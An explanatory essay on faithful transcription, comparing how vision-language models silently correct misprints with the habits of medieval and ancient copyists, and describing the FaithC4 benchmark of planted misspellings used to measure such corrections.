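# Faithful transcription and silent correction in vision-language models

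## What it means to copy a document faithfully

Faithful transcription means copying a document's words, spelling and punctuation as they appear, mistakes included. Libraries, archives and publishers long relied on optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts images of text into machine-readable text. Many now use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. These models handle clean print well, but they sometimes replace a word on the page with the one a reader would expect. For example, the final report of a Canadian public inquiry contains the misprint "enable theme to provide". When Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 converted the report from PDF, it wrote "enable them to provide" and didn't mark the change.

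*Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, a study by the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, classifies such a change as editing, even when the result is sensible. The inquiry's writers surely meant "them", and many readers would welcome the correction. Whether it counts as an error depends on the kind of copy those readers wanted. An unmarked change toward an expected wording, like this one, is a silent correction.

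### Three kinds of copy

A diplomatic transcription keeps the spelling, punctuation and errors of the source. (The name comes from diplomatics, the study of charters and other official documents.) If the source has "enable theme to provide", a diplomatic transcription keeps "theme". A normalised text replaces forms in the source with more standard, modern or expected ones, so it changes "theme" to "them". An edited text may make the same change, but it marks the correction so that a reader can recover the original wording.

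In practice there are no sharp boundaries between these. Driscoll describes a scale in *Levels of transcription*. At the strict end, the transcriber keeps line breaks, capitals, unexpanded abbreviations and different shapes of the same letter. At the other end, the transcriber keeps the words and modernises everything else, sometimes so thoroughly that Driscoll doubts whether the result is still a transcription. The scale builds on the bibliographer W. W. Greg's distinction between "substantives", the actual words of a text, and "accidentals", surface features such as spelling and punctuation. "Theme" is hard to place in either category because a slip of one letter has produced a different word.

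Editors have several ways of marking what they change. Driscoll reports that in print they commonly put letters the scribe left out in angle brackets, and mark the correction of an obvious misspelling with an asterisk and a note giving the original form. Fuller editions have an apparatus, a set of notes listing the readings the editor rejected. A reading is the wording of a particular copy at a particular place. An editor can also leave an error alone and write "[sic]" (Latin for "thus") after it.

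Digital editions use tags for the same purpose, most often those of the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a shared standard for marking up texts. The Women Writers Project's *Errors in the original*, a guide for people who encode early printed books, explains what each tag tells a reader. The tag "sic" confirms that the odd reading really is in the source and that the transcriber did not introduce it. The tag "corr" signals a correction, though used alone it hides what stood there before. An encoder who wants both puts them side by side:

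`enable <choice><sic>theme</sic><corr>them</corr></choice> to provide`

For text lost to damage, Driscoll recommends the tag "supplied" if the editor can reconstruct the text with near certainty. If the editor cannot, he recommends "gap", with the reason for the gap and its extent noted.

Copying a document faithfully requires some idea of what an error is. The Women Writers Project advises encoders of older books to judge a spelling by how it sounds. By that test, "queane" is a period spelling of "queen" and needs no correction, while "ihside" is a misprint of "inside".

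Many copies come with no explanation, so readers rely on habitual assumptions, which Sperberg-McQueen, Huitfeldt and Marcoux (2026) try to set out in *Transcriptional implicature*. Unless told otherwise, readers may take a transcript to be complete (it leaves out nothing in the source), pure (it adds nothing) and identical in type (each letter or word is the same letter or word as its counterpart in the source). A project can suspend any of these assumptions by saying so. In one of the paper's examples, the editors of William Penn's papers announce that they keep misspellings without writing "[sic]" and put their own interpolations in square brackets. A reader who has seen that notice can attribute a strange spelling to the manuscript.

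Silent normalisation is a harder case for this scheme. Changing "queane" to "queen" alters the letters but arguably not the word, so the copy may still be identical in type at the level of words. Defending "them" in the same way would require treating the printed "theme" as a misspelling of "them". Sperberg-McQueen and colleagues point out that transcribers do read this charitably when wear or difficult handwriting leaves them in doubt. The letters in the inquiry report were not in doubt.

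### Who needs which

A statute is binding in the words the legislature passed, so an editor who corrects them risks changing the law. The editors of the United States Code therefore print misspelled words and duplicate or missing punctuation exactly as Congress enacted them, with a footnote where needed to indicate the probable error, according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features*. The first page of *The Code of Laws of the United States of America* has such a footnote, which reads "So in original. Does not conform to section catchline." (A catchline is a section's heading.) The editors sometimes adjust fonts, spacing and margins without marking the changes, but they disclose this practice in the guide.

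Historians often want two versions of a document, one exact and one easy to read. The Newton Project's *A Brief Guide to Our Editorial Policies* promises strict fidelity to what Isaac Newton wrote, including obvious errors, each with a note and a proposed correction. From the same marked-up file, the project also generates a normalised view for general reading, with the errors corrected and the deletions hidden. Readers of that view never see many of the most intimate passages in John Conduitt's draft account of Newton's childhood, because those passages are marked for deletion. Such changes can be an even bigger problem for historians of language. VARIENG's *Editorial practice* warns that modern punctuation and word division in editions of medieval texts can lead linguists to assume that medieval scribes thought about phrases and clauses much as people do now.

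The rule for reading aids is strict. "A transcriber does not edit text," states *Braille Formats* (2016), the guidelines of the Braille Authority of North America (BANA), which also require the transcriber to keep the wording and sequence of the print. Braille cannot reproduce every font or format, so the transcriber should make the reader aware of what is lost, for instance in a transcriber's note. This strictness makes sense because a blind reader usually cannot check the braille or synthetic speech against the printed page and has to rely on the copy.

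VLM developers have not settled which of these products a model should deliver. *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for making models attend more closely to the image, calls it an open question whether models should correct spelling or strictly reproduce it. Probably no single answer suits all users. A model can serve a casual reader well by writing "them", as long as nobody takes the result for a diplomatic transcription.

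### How OCR and VLMs turn an image into text

A scanned page is a grid of pixels. Traditional OCR, meaning systems without a large language model, mostly processes it in stages. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) lists these as layout analysis, text detection and text recognition. The software separates columns, headings and pictures, then finds the lines of text, then converts each line into characters. Older programs cut the line into single letters and compared each with features that engineers had designed by hand. Current ones typically use a neural network that moves along the whole line and scores the characters of its alphabet at each narrow slice. Given an image of the word "theme", the network scores t, h, e, m and e highly in turn and outputs those letters. It typically makes visual mistakes, such as outputting c for e.

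*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a connector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the transcription one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the image, the user's instruction and the text it has already written. If the page says "enable theme to", both "theme" and "them" are candidates after "enable". The image supports "theme", but the language model has learned from an enormous amount of text that "enable them to" is common and "enable theme to" hardly ever occurs.

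A model's language prior is its expectation about what text is likely before it weighs the evidence of the image. The prior often helps a model recover a smudged word from the sentence around it. It also explains why a VLM shown the typo "prbolem" will often return "problem", the example Lee and colleagues give. They describe the prior as strong in general-purpose VLMs, weaker in VLMs tuned for OCR, and practically absent from traditional OCR.

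Traditional systems can also use expectations about which words are likely. *Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025), a survey, describes recognisers that re-score their candidate transcriptions with a small language model, such as one that estimates how likely each word is given the few words before it. A VLM's expectations are stronger, and its output is less constrained. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) notes that the recognition task constrains both the alphabet and the length of a traditional system's output. A VLM generates open-ended text, and nothing in the procedure forces each word to correspond to a mark on the page.

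### Weighing the page against expectation

Bayes' rule gives a compact way to think about the conflict:

P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

The left side is the probability that the page has a certain text, given the image. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(image | text), the likelihood, is the probability of getting this image if the page has that text, so it measures how well the text explains the ink. P(text) is the prior. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* already stated the rule for OCR in 1996, which is to choose the text that makes the product on the right largest.

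Comparing two readings requires only ratios. Suppose the context "enable … to provide" makes "them" 10,000 times more likely than "theme" before anyone looks at the page, and the image fits "theme" 1,000 times better than "them" because there is plainly something after the m. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 1,000 to 10,000, or 1 to 10, for "theme". If those are the only two candidates, "them" has a probability of about 91 per cent, despite strong visual evidence against it. "Theme" becomes the more probable reading only when the image fits it more than 10,000 times better than "them". If the image fits it 100,000 times better, "theme" has a probability of about 91 per cent.

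The same ink can therefore be read as different words in different sentences. In "the main … of the chapter", the prior favours "theme", so even a faint final e would be enough to produce that reading. A misprint is nearly the worst case for a reader of this kind, because the context makes the misprinted word improbable.

These numbers are illustrative, and a VLM only approximates such a rule. One network produces a single probability for each possible next token, mixing the influence of the image and the language, rather than computing a likelihood and a prior separately and multiplying them. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to separate these influences on printed editions of Ancient Greek by comparing the probability of each token with and without the image. In olmOCR-2-7B, the image contributed less to wrong but fluent words than to ordinary confusions of similar letters, as one would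 expect if the prior was supplying those words. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to the fluent errors, so a plausible wrong word doesn't by itself prove that the model ignored the page.

### Measuring errors in a copy

Researchers usually score a transcription by comparing it with a reference text that they take to be correct. The character error rate (CER), as *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) defines it in a study of texts in Lakota, counts the smallest number of substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) of characters that separate output from reference, and divides by the number of characters in the reference (N):

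CER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) is the same sum with words in place of characters. In both, lower is better.

The invented line "After the call, Mae drove to the school." has 40 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, and eight words, counting each comma or full stop as part of the word before it. Three faulty copies of it score as follows.

| Output | What changed | CER | WER |
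|---|---|---|---|
| After the call, **Mac** drove to the school. | A surname became another surname | 1/40 = 2.5% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| After the **call.** Mae drove to the school. | A comma became a full stop | 1/40 = 2.5% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| After the **ca1l,** Mae drove to the school. | A letter became a digit | 1/40 = 2.5% | 1/8 = 12.5% |

A reader will notice the digit and can correct it, and the full stop matters little. But the changed surname puts a different person in the car, and the line still looks correct. Gemini made this kind of error in its first conversion of the inquiry report, when it printed "Mac" for the surname "Mae". On a full page of 3,500 characters and 600 words, one such wrong letter would add about 0.03 percentage points to the CER and 0.17 to the WER. Gardella and colleagues object to both measures because they treat all errors alike, regardless of how the errors affect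 the meaning.

Both measures also depend on the reference being faithful to the document. If the person who prepared a reference for the inquiry report had corrected "theme" to "them", Gemini's output would have matched it at that word, and a faithful copy would have been marked wrong for one insertion.

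## How copyists change texts and how scholars classify the changes

Copyists also made silent corrections, and authors complained about the practice. At the end of the fourth century, the biblical scholar Jerome apologised to a friend for the state of some books he was sending. He wrote that the copyists had put down what they understood instead of what they found, and had shown their own errors while trying to correct other people's. *Scribal Errors in Ancient Greek and Latin Manuscript Traditions* (Rossini, 2021) quotes the letter and a similar complaint from the physician Galen.

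For most ancient works, no manuscript in the author's hand survives. Each surviving copy was made from an earlier one, called its exemplar, and the number of copies between it and the original is unknown. Textual critics compare the surviving copies, which they call witnesses, to work out what the author wrote. To do that, they need to know how copyists tend to change a text, and they have published collections of copying errors since the sixteenth century.

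### Errors at each step of copying

A copyist reads a few words, holds them in memory, writes them down and looks back at the exemplar for the place to continue. Each step produces its own errors.

Reading errors occur when the copyist mistakes one letter for another. In Aeschylus' play *Persians*, the chorus says that Athens has a "spring of silver", meaning its mines. Rossini reports that one manuscript in Florence has *pygē* ("buttock") instead of *pēgē* ("spring"). The words differ by a single vowel. Later medieval Greek speakers pronounced the two vowels alike, so the error may come as much from sound as from sight, even if the copyist worked alone.

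Hearing affects copying because copyists repeat the words to themselves between reading and writing. In his 1911 manual of copying errors, the French Latinist Louis Havet called this an inner dictation and warned that someone speaking clearly nearby could displace it. Copyists hold the words in memory only for a moment, as the palaeographer Alphonse Dain remarked, but that is long enough to replace a word with a synonym. Jean Le Clerc had already argued in his *Ars Critica* of 1697 that such changes happen because people attend to the sense as well as the words when they write, and over a long passage often remember the sense better.

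Lapses of memory also change word order. James Royse, who has studied the habits of early Christian scribes in detail, thinks many transpositions began when a scribe left out a word, noticed, and put it in at the next opportunity. He defends the idea in a reply to reviewers in *SBL Boston, Book Review of James Royse Scribal Habits in Early Greek NT Papyri* (2009).

How much text a copyist takes in at a glance affects the kind of error they make. *The Habits of New Testament Copyists* (Head, 2004) summarises Ernest Colwell's conclusions about the scribes of three early New Testament papyri, P45, P66 and P75. The scribe of P75 copied carefully, letter by letter. The scribe of P66 copied by syllables and often wrote nonsense. The scribe of P45 copied whole phrases and clauses, and conveyed the meaning in fewer words. A scribe who copies longer units relies more on memory, and words supplied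 from memory tend to read well. However, Colwell inferred these units from the errors themselves, and Royse's reply warns against using such patterns to reconstruct a scribe's psychology.

At the writing step, a copyist can mistakenly repeat letters or words. Textual critics call this dittography, and *Disturbing Dittographies* (Wallace and McGuire, 2024) cites one definition under which the repetition may be a single letter or several words. A papyrus of the philosopher Philodemus, from the library at Herculaneum, has an extra *tē* in *semnotēta* ("dignity"), and the same extra syllable when the word recurs shortly afterwards. Philodemus' editor Richard Janko thinks such pairs occur because the copyist's mind half notices the first error and makes another.

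Copyists do the most damage when they look back at the source text and try to find their place. In Matthew 20:19, Jesus foretells that his captors will mock, flog and crucify him, and that he will rise on the third day. One manuscript leaves out "and crucify". The Greek words for "flog" (*mastigōsai*) and "crucify" (*staurōsai*) have the same ending, so a copyist who had just written the first and looked back for that ending could easily land on the second and carry on from there. The independent researcher Andrew Wilson lists the omission in the online discussion *more difficult reading* (2009) and points out that it leaves a resurrection without a death. This error is eye-skip, which textual critics call homoeoteleuton when the endings match and homoeoarcton when the beginnings do. A skip backwards makes the copyist write a passage twice.

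Eye-skip accounts for long omissions better than for short ones. In *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, Wilson (2011) found matching beginnings or endings in 35 per cent of 1,712 omissions, but in 74 per cent of those of eight words or more.

### Changes toward an expected text

Misreadings and skips can make a text obviously faulty, but other changes are much harder to notice because they make the text look better than the exemplar, or at least more normal.

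In trivialisation, a copyist replaces a rare or difficult word with a common one. In Luke 24:37 the disciples see the risen Jesus and take him for a ghost. Most manuscripts describe them as *ptoēthentes*, "startled", from an uncommon verb. Codex Sinaiticus, a fourth-century Greek Bible, has *phobēthentes*, "frightened", from the ordinary verb for being afraid.

Modernisation brings an old text into line with current usage. Codex Claromontanus, a manuscript from about the fifth century, has Paul's letters in Greek and an early Latin translation side by side. Scribes copied it in the ninth and tenth centuries, when the Vulgate had become the usual Latin Bible. In *A Fresh Approach to New Testament Scribal Habits* (2018), Alan Farnes compared the copies with the codex and found that most of their changes to the Latin brought it closer to the Vulgate.

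Copyists could also change a text's dialect. A Cambridge manuscript of a work by Richard the hermit has a note saying that someone had translated it "oute of Northarn tunge into Sutharne" so that southerners would understand it better. Wendy Scase quotes the note in a chapter of *Current Explorations in Middle English* (Stenroos, Mäkinen and colleagues, 2019). The note means this change wasn't silent, but most copies have no such note.

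In a grammatical correction, a copyist repairs what looks like a mistake in the language. The oldest manuscripts of Revelation 1:4 contain a greeting of peace "from he who is", with "he who is" in the nominative although the preposition requires the genitive. Many later manuscripts have "from God, he who is". The added word, "God", is in the genitive, as the preposition requires.

Harmonisation makes a passage agree with its surroundings or with a similar passage elsewhere. In P46, a papyrus of Paul's letters, the wording of the Last Supper at 1 Corinthians 11:24 has become closer to Matthew 26:26, according to *Scribal Harmonisation as clue to Religious Identity?* (2019). The other passage can even come from an unrelated work. In one of Horace's odes, a village (*pagus*) takes a holiday in the meadows with the idle ox, but some manuscripts have a leopard (*pardus*) in place of the village.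 A copyist evidently had in mind Isaiah's prophecy that the leopard will lie down with the kid.

Hypercorrection is an error in which a writer uses a form they wrongly believe to be the proper or older one. In Domesday Book, the English land survey of 1086, the Latin word *ecclesia* ("church") often begins with *æ*. Medieval speakers pronounced *ae* and *e* alike, and writers who knew that many Latin words should have *ae* also used it in some words that had never had it.

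Finally, a copyist can fill a gap with a guess. The geographer Strabo tells how the heirs of one of Aristotle's followers hid the philosopher's books underground, where damp made holes in them. Apellicon of Teos, a book collector, bought them, had them copied, and filled the holes incorrectly. Readers who had only the new copies could not tell which words Apellicon had added.

A single change can belong to several of these classes. The next words in Luke 24:37 say that the disciples were "full of fear" (*emphoboi*), which shares a root with *phobēthentes*. The scribe of Sinaiticus, or of an earlier copy, may have replaced a rare verb with a common one or looked ahead to *emphoboi* while copying. Either could have produced *phobēthentes*.

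Intention is even harder to establish. In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, a messenger reports that death holds a man "in the tomb", but three manuscripts have "in the house". The editor Roger Dawe prefers "house" and suspects that "tomb" began as somebody's explanatory note. Rossini thinks a copyist may have swapped the words without noticing. She argues more broadly that scholars have treated errors as mechanical whenever two words look alike and as deliberate whenever they don't, ignoring the possibility that a copyist unconsciously substituted a sensible word. That seems right, so a wrong reading that reads smoothly is poor evidence that anyone decided to change the text.

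### The harder reading

If copyists tend to replace the strange with the familiar, an editor choosing between two readings has some reason to prefer the stranger one. Rabbeinu Tam, a twelfth-century French rabbi, argued that a difficult wording in the Talmud must come from its author, since students don't correct a text to make it difficult. In the early sixteenth century, Erasmus applied the same reasoning to the New Testament. When the Church Fathers mentioned two readings, he gave more weight to the one that seemed absurd at first glance, because a careless or poorly educated reader would have taken offence at it and changed it.

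Johann Albrecht Bengel stated the principle in 1725 as *proclivi scriptioni praestat ardua* ("the hard reading is better than the easy one") and used it in his Greek New Testament of 1734. Johann Jakob Griesbach included a version among the fifteen rules of his 1796 edition. Scholars now usually call the principle *lectio difficilior potior* ("the harder reading is stronger").

The inference has the same form as the weighing of "theme" against "them". Call the harder reading H and the easier one E. If the author wrote H, a copyist must have turned H into E. If the author wrote E, a copyist must have turned E into H. So, for two readings at the same place:

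odds that H is original = [P(H → E) / P(E → H)] × [P(author wrote H) / P(author wrote E)]

The first bracket compares how likely copyists are to make each change, and the second compares how likely the author was to use each wording. Suppose, with invented figures, that copyists are 20 times as likely to change *ptoēthentes* to *phobēthentes* as the reverse, and that Luke was four times as likely to choose *phobēthentes*, the more common verb. The odds that he wrote *ptoēthentes* are then 20 × 1/4, or 5 to 1.

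Both brackets can also favor the easier reading. A prophecy that leaves out the crucifixion is harder than one that includes it, but an eye-skip could easily have caused the omission, so P(E → H) is high, and Matthew is unlikely to have written the shorter version. The same is true of the silver buttock. Any nonsense produced by a slip is "harder" than the text it replaced, so the rule only makes sense for readings that the author could plausibly have written and that no obvious accident explains. The classicist Martin West therefore distinguished a more difficult reading from a more unlikely one.

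The rule may also fail to decide between readings. P75 and Codex Vaticanus, another fourth-century Bible, have a third verb at Luke 24:37, *throēthentes*, "alarmed", which is also rare. A contributor to *more difficult reading* tries to decide by counting how often each verb appears in the New Testament. Differences of one or two occurrences are weak evidence, and the rule does little here beyond ruling out *phobēthentes*.

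### Counting what copyists did

Critics long stated such rules without measuring anything. In the 1960s, Colwell began to measure scribal habits by collecting singular readings, which are readings found in only one known manuscript. If no other witness agrees with a papyrus at some place, its own scribe most likely made the change. *Scribal Habits in Early Greek New Testament Papyri* (Royse, 2010), which began as a 1981 dissertation, extended the method from Colwell's three papyri to the six most extensive early ones and also studied their corrections.

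According to Head's summary of Royse's results, the scribes had distinct habits. The scribe of P46 confused similar sounds and regularly left out text, while the scribe of P47 spelled badly but tended to improve the grammar and style. The scribe of P72 often left out one word at a time. Across the six papyri, the most common kind of corruption was harmonisation, usually to the immediate context.

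The scribe of P46 often skipped from one word to a similar one and left out the text between them, so Royse discounts P46 as evidence for a short reading when such a skip could have produced it.

The counts most weakened another old rule, *lectio brevior potior*, "the shorter reading is stronger". Griesbach had justified it on the grounds that "scribes were much more prone to add than to omit". In the six papyri, however, Royse counted 337 omissions and 130 additions (72 and 28 per cent, by Wilson's calculation). Wilson surveyed both earlier and later manuscripts across 33 chapters of the New Testament and found 1,712 omissions and 1,088 additions. Omissions outnumbered additions in every group of books and every type of manuscript he examined.

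Griesbach's defenders reply that his full rule was subtler than its short form. He made exceptions for small omissions and for eye-skip, and Dirk Jongkind, who studied Codex Sinaiticus, observed that most of Royse's omissions fall under those exceptions. Wilson finds this unconvincing because omissions of one or two words make up 81 per cent of his total, so an exception for them leaves few cases for the rule to cover. Royse concedes that Griesbach's full statement is more complicated, but says modern editors have mostly used the simple version. He calls that version "fundamentally mistaken" and wonders whether there was ever any evidence for it.

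Even if most copyists shortened texts, the texts could still grow over the centuries, because revisers and correctors also changed them. In Codex Sinaiticus, correctors repaired 56 of the 62 singular omissions that Wilson counted, but a smaller share of the additions (28 of 36). Wilson's 2026 book, with the same title as his earlier article, raises the count of probable scribal errors to more than ten thousand and again finds more omissions than additions.

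Wilson has applied the same method to the rule of preferring the harder reading, with more debatable results. He sorted 2,279 singular readings from eleven chapters by their effect on the text. By his count, 558 were nonsense, 244 made sense but made the passage harder to understand, and only eight made it easier. Most of the rest affected only the style or made no discernible difference. Where the style changed, harsher readings outnumbered smoother ones by 606 to 188. He then checked earlier studies and found five improvements in sense among Colwell's 1,014 singular readings and nine among Royse's 1,125. In the 2009 discussion he had concluded that such figures put the harder-reading rule "out of business".

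Wilson's totals show how often copyists made readings harder or easier across a whole text, but an editor needs to know how two particular readings arose at one place. Most of any text is fairly easy, so a slip can create a difficulty in many more places than a copyist can remove one. Slips also produce many different readings. A copyist with *phobēthentes* in the exemplar can go wrong in dozens of ways, very few of which produce another good Greek verb that fits the sentence, whereas a copyist who simplifies *ptoēthentes* will probably arrive at *phobēthentes*.

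A count of singular readings may miss these simplifications, because two scribes who independently choose the same easy word produce a reading that is no longer singular. Wilson anticipated a version of this objection and checked 750 readings with slight support from other manuscripts, of which only four improved the sense. His check weakens the objection, but it can't detect an easier reading that spread to hundreds of manuscripts.

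Easier readings can also come from correctors. Among the singular readings that somebody later corrected, Wilson found 145 that were nonsense, 42 that were harder in sense and none that were easier. A correction is visible in the manuscript where it was made, but the next scribe can copy the corrected text without any sign of the earlier reading. Farnes found that the two scribes of Codex Sangermanensis, the ninth-century copy of Claromontanus, usually followed the same corrector of their exemplar. So easier readings may appear in later copies because of correctors, whose job was to remove difficulties, and the rule can hold even if ordinary copyists rarely improved anything.

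### When the exemplar survives

All these counts depend on reconstructing the text each scribe was copying. Barbara Aland, another specialist in the papyri, objected that studying only singular readings ignores most of each papyrus. She instead compared the papyri with the standard printed Greek text. Wilson argues in reply that the editors of that text preferred shorter readings, so it isn't a neutral standard for testing whether scribes omit words.

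Farnes avoided the problem by studying copies whose exemplars still exist. He identified 22 such New Testament manuscripts and analysed a selection. One was a commentary manuscript of John's Gospel that Camillus Venetus copied in the sixteenth century. In more than 4,000 words, Venetus added one word and omitted seven, and he made 2.22 changes of all kinds per thousand words. When Farnes applied the singular-reading method to the same copy, as if the exemplar were lost, it produced an error rate less than half the true one.

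None of his scribes added more words than they lost, though some added as many as they lost. He concludes that editors shouldn't use length at all to decide which reading is original, which is more cautious than reversing the old rule and preferring the longer reading. His sample is small, and the earliest of the direct copies dates from the ninth century, long after Royse's papyri.

The scribes who copied Claromontanus knew Latin well and Greek hardly at all. In the Greek passages Farnes checked, they added and omitted no words, and their errors often produced something that wasn't a Greek word. In the Latin, they omitted words and made many substitutions, most of which brought the text closer to the Vulgate, but they wrote very little nonsense.

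One of the two copies, Sangermanensis, had two scribes. The one who apparently knew enough Greek to pronounce it made many spelling changes, while the other, who probably knew less, made only one. Farnes calls his conclusion tentative, and a handful of scribes is too few to establish a general rule. Still, people who don't know a language have no expectations to impose on it, so their mistakes are rarer but conspicuous.

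### Three ways of copying Middle English

Scribes in late medieval England usually knew the language they were copying, but often used a different dialect of it. English had no standard spelling, and a scribe from the south might receive a book full of northern words and endings. In a 1973 article, Angus McIntosh described three things such a scribe might do. He could leave the language more or less unchanged, which McIntosh thought somewhat rare. He could convert it into his own dialect, making a great many changes to spelling, word forms and vocabulary, or he could do something in between. McIntosh considered both conversion and the mixed approach common.

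Suppose a southern scribe copies a northern text that has *whilk* for "which" and *kirk* for "church". If he keeps both words, he is practising what Michael Benskin and Margaret Laing named literatim copying, from the Latin for "letter by letter". If he writes *which* and *chirche*, he produces what McIntosh had called a translated text. A scribe who mixes the two dialects may write *which* but keep *kirk*, and McIntosh called the resulting texts *Mischsprachen*, German for "mixed languages".

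The three types underlie McIntosh, Samuels and Benskin's *A Linguistic Atlas of Late Mediaeval English* (1986), which maps the written dialects of the period. Earlier dialect scholars had avoided literary manuscripts because they thought repeated copying had contaminated the language. The atlas treats a thoroughly translated copy as good evidence of the scribe's dialect rather than the author's. Literatim copies can also be evidence, although they sometimes contain the scribe's own spellings, which Benskin and Laing call "show-throughs".

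The atlas also suggests why translation was so common. Scribes who wrote a joined hand had to take in more than one letter at a time, and many of them worked mainly in English, without the discipline of copying Latin. The first reason fits Colwell's view that, in the papyri, scribes who copied in larger units were freer with the wording. The need to keep their place may have made scribes copy some words more exactly. Scase reports that Jacob Thaisen links the letter-for-letter copying of the first words of verse lines to place-finding and the avoidance of eye-skip.

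Scase doubts that the scheme describes real scribes very well. It assumes that each scribe had a natural local spelling, which he either used or suppressed. But most paid copying was in Latin or French, so it's unclear why a scribe would have acquired a local English system at all. Merja Stenroos similarly objects that completely consistent usage unaffected by the exemplar is an abstraction.

Some manuscripts also fit poorly with the idea that scribes translated texts to help local readers. In Harley MS 2409, a collection in the British Library, a single scribe copied four texts, each in its own consistent dialect. McIntosh himself concluded that this scribe had hardly changed any of them.

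## Misspellings planted on clean pages: the FaithC4 experiment

Farnes could count his scribes' changes exactly because the manuscripts they copied from still exist. Researchers testing models can do the same by creating the original themselves. They take an ordinary text, misspell some of its words, turn it into a clean page image and ask a model to copy it. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues published FaithC4, a set of 1,455 such pages, and used it to compare 15 systems.

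### Why the page has to be legible

When a smudge hides part of a word, a model that writes the expected word may have made a reasonable guess, and its output doesn't show how much of the word it could see. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Seeing is Believing?* by blurring or covering characters on identity cards, receipts and other documents and asking models to read them. Under the rules they used to train their own model, if the t and the i in an image of "Beautiful" are completely hidden, the model should write a space in place of those letters instead of filling in what it can't see.

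A misspelling planted on a clean page is fully legible, so the model has no missing text to guess. If the page has "prbolem" in sharp type and the model writes "problem", its output contradicts what is clearly printed. The model might still have misread the letters, so the experiment needs controls. The unaltered version of each page shows whether the model can read that typeface at that size. Traditional OCR, which has hardly any language prior, shows whether the altered words are legible. Strings of random letters show whether the model can copy unfamiliar text at all. A model that copies "xkpmewqi" correctly but turns "sdanartd" into "standard" can evidently read strings that aren't words, but makes errors when a string resembles a familiar word.

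The method also makes the reference text reliable, because the researchers know every letter they put on the page and don't need a human transcriber, who might have corrected the errors. Karamolegkou and colleagues applied the same logic to Ancient Greek. They swapped or shuffled letters and words before producing the page images, reasoning that a system guided by the page should copy even nonsense, while one that relies on its knowledge of Greek will tend to repair it.

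### The pages and the systems

FaithC4 has 500 English pages, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean. In the English pages, Lee and colleagues altered words of four letters or more in three ways. Scrambling shuffles the letters but keeps the first and last in place in words of five letters or more. Random substitution replaces each letter with an arbitrary one. Look-alike substitution replaces letters with others of similar shape, such as o for a, or rn for m. In an earlier version of the study, Lee and colleagues use the example "standard", which becomes "sdanartd", "xkpmewqi" and "stsnbard" respectively.

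Each kind of alteration changed about 5 per cent of the characters. On an English page of roughly 600 words, that meant altering 25 to 46 words. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the researchers altered runs of four characters instead and left out scrambling.

The look-alike pages are the weakest evidence of silent correction, and the scrambled pages are the better test. In the earlier version, the traditional program Tesseract produced the original word in about 15 per cent of its errors on look-alike words, but almost never in its errors on scrambled ones. The original words it produced on look-alike pages were probably plain misreadings, since a program that mistakes "rn" for "m" will turn "rnodern" into "modern" without using any knowledge of the word.

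The 15 systems comprised eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialised for OCR, and two traditional programs, Tesseract and docTR. Five of the general-purpose models were small, with about four billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) or fewer. The other three were Google's and OpenAI's lighter models: Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. The general-purpose models were instructed to extract all the text and output nothing else. The prompt didn't mention misspellings, so the results show what these models do by default.

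### Added errors by type of system

The three types of system performed similarly on unaltered English pages. Thirteen of the 15 systems had a word error rate below 1.5 per cent, including Tesseract at 0.31 per cent, the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B at 0.22 and the specialised LightOnOCR-2-1B at 0.14.

The systems differed more on the altered pages. Lee and colleagues measured how much each system's word error rate rose from the original pages to the altered ones. It rose by less than 0.8 percentage points for the traditional programs, by 0.1 to 3.4 points for the specialised VLMs, and by up to 6.9 points for the general-purpose VLMs. For every system except Tesseract, random letters raised the error rate less than either scrambling or look-alikes did. This would be expected if language priors cause much of the increase, because a string of random letters doesn't resemble any particular word.

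Gemini-3-Flash doesn't fit the ranking. It is a general-purpose model, but no alteration raised its English error rate by more than 0.23 points, which puts it level with traditional OCR. A system's type is therefore only a rough guide to how faithfully it copies text.

Gemini-3-Flash also silently corrects misspellings in other settings. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) generated 781 images of scenes in which a sign or label has a misspelled word, such as "ieopard" for "leopard", and the surroundings suggest the correct one. Gemini-3-Flash returned the conventional spelling for 11 per cent of the clear images, and the rates for the 15 model variants tested ranged from 8 to 59 per cent. The scene itself accounts for a good part of this. When the researchers painted everything outside the target word grey, the rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 30 to 11 per cent, although the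 pixels of the word were the same. A plain page of running text has no surrounding scene to suggest the correct word, so good performance on FaithC4 may not carry over to a photograph of a shop front.

The order of the three types held in Chinese and Korean too, but the comparison is less reliable there. Tesseract got 40 per cent of the words wrong on *unaltered* Korean pages, and docTR supports neither language, so traditional OCR can't be used to confirm that the altered Korean words were legible. The added errors were also larger in Korean than in English for the same model. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 4.18 points in Korean against 1.50 in English, and even Gemini-3-Flash went from 0.12 in English to 1.61 in Korean.

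### How often the models restored the original word

To separate silent corrections from other errors, Lee and colleagues sorted the outputs for scrambled English words into four classes: rewritten (the output is the original, correctly spelled word), close, moderate and wrong. Rewritten words made up 27 per cent of these outputs for Qwen3.5-4B and 59 per cent for olmOCR-2-7B, a specialised model. The paper describes the 27 per cent as the share of perturbed words that Qwen3.5-4B rewrites.

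That description is almost certainly mistaken. The four classes add up to 100 per cent, and none of them is for words the system copied correctly. If the figures covered all the scrambled words, Tesseract would have failed on every one, but the paper elsewhere gives Tesseract's error rate on scrambled words as 0.69 per cent. The figures must be shares of the errors. Lee and colleagues define the matching figures in the earlier version as a breakdown of the cases where a model failed to copy the altered word.

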